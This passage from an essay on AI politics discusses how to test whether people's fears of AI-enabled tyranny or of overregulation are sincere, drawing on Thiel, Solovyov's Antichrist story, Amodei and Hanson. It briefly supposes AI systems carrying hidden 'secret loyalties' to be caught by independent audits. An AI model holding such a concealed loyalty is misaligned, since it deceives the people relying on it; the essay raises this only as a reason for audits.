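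Lichtenberg doesn't conclude that Thiel is insincere, since Thiel has studied these ideas for a long time. Lichtenberg's more serious complaint is that the theory leaves no room for discussion, because nobody can negotiate the details of a good regulation with people they consider servants of the Antichrist. He takes a test from a story Thiel admires, by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov. In the story, the Antichrist offers each Christian church what it has always wanted, until an old monk asks him what he believes about Christ and he can't answer. Lichtenberg's version of the test is to ask what people believe when they have nothing to gain from believing it.

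Listeners can seldom tell directly whether a speaker's fear of tyranny is sincere, but they can see whether he supports remedies that go against his own interests. A developer who fears AI-enabled tyranny should welcome independent audits for secret loyalties and limits on his own access to his company's best systems. If he wants such limits only for foreigners and competitors, he is asking us to trust him with the power he fears in others. Someone who fears a state that monitors everything people type should worry about regulators and also about the sale of surveillance tools.

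In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei complains that some people worried about AI have "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them". He runs Anthropic, so he has an interest in resisting a ban on its products. But he also wants limits on how democracies use AI against their own citizens, which could cost his company government business. That is some evidence that his concern about tyranny is sincere, but it doesn't settle whether the actions he calls extreme are justified.

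Speakers should also demand equally good evidence for both dangers. In his post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Hanson says he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage. It is fair to ask for such data, and equally fair to ask for it from people who expect safety rules to lead to world government. International bodies such as the United Nations and the World Trade Organization have hardly been growing stronger. Hanson accepts that it may be very hard to weigh unlikely disasters that favour more government against unlikely disasters that favour less. He recommends improving government to get more of its benefits and fewer of its dangers.

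People who call for strict AI rules need the same scrutiny. A company might support rules that its smaller competitors can't afford to follow, and a government might value a licensing system mainly because it shows officials what everyone is building. Their warnings about misaligned AI could be true even if they have these motives.

When a developer says he must hurry or a tyrant will win, a listener can ask what he would do if the rival offered to stop. An agreement that both sides could verify would remove the danger he describes, so he should be eager to work out how inspectors could check it. He may reasonably doubt that the rival would keep its word. But if he has no interest in verification, or finds a new reason to hurry once the rival has agreed, fear of a tyrant was probably not his main reason.
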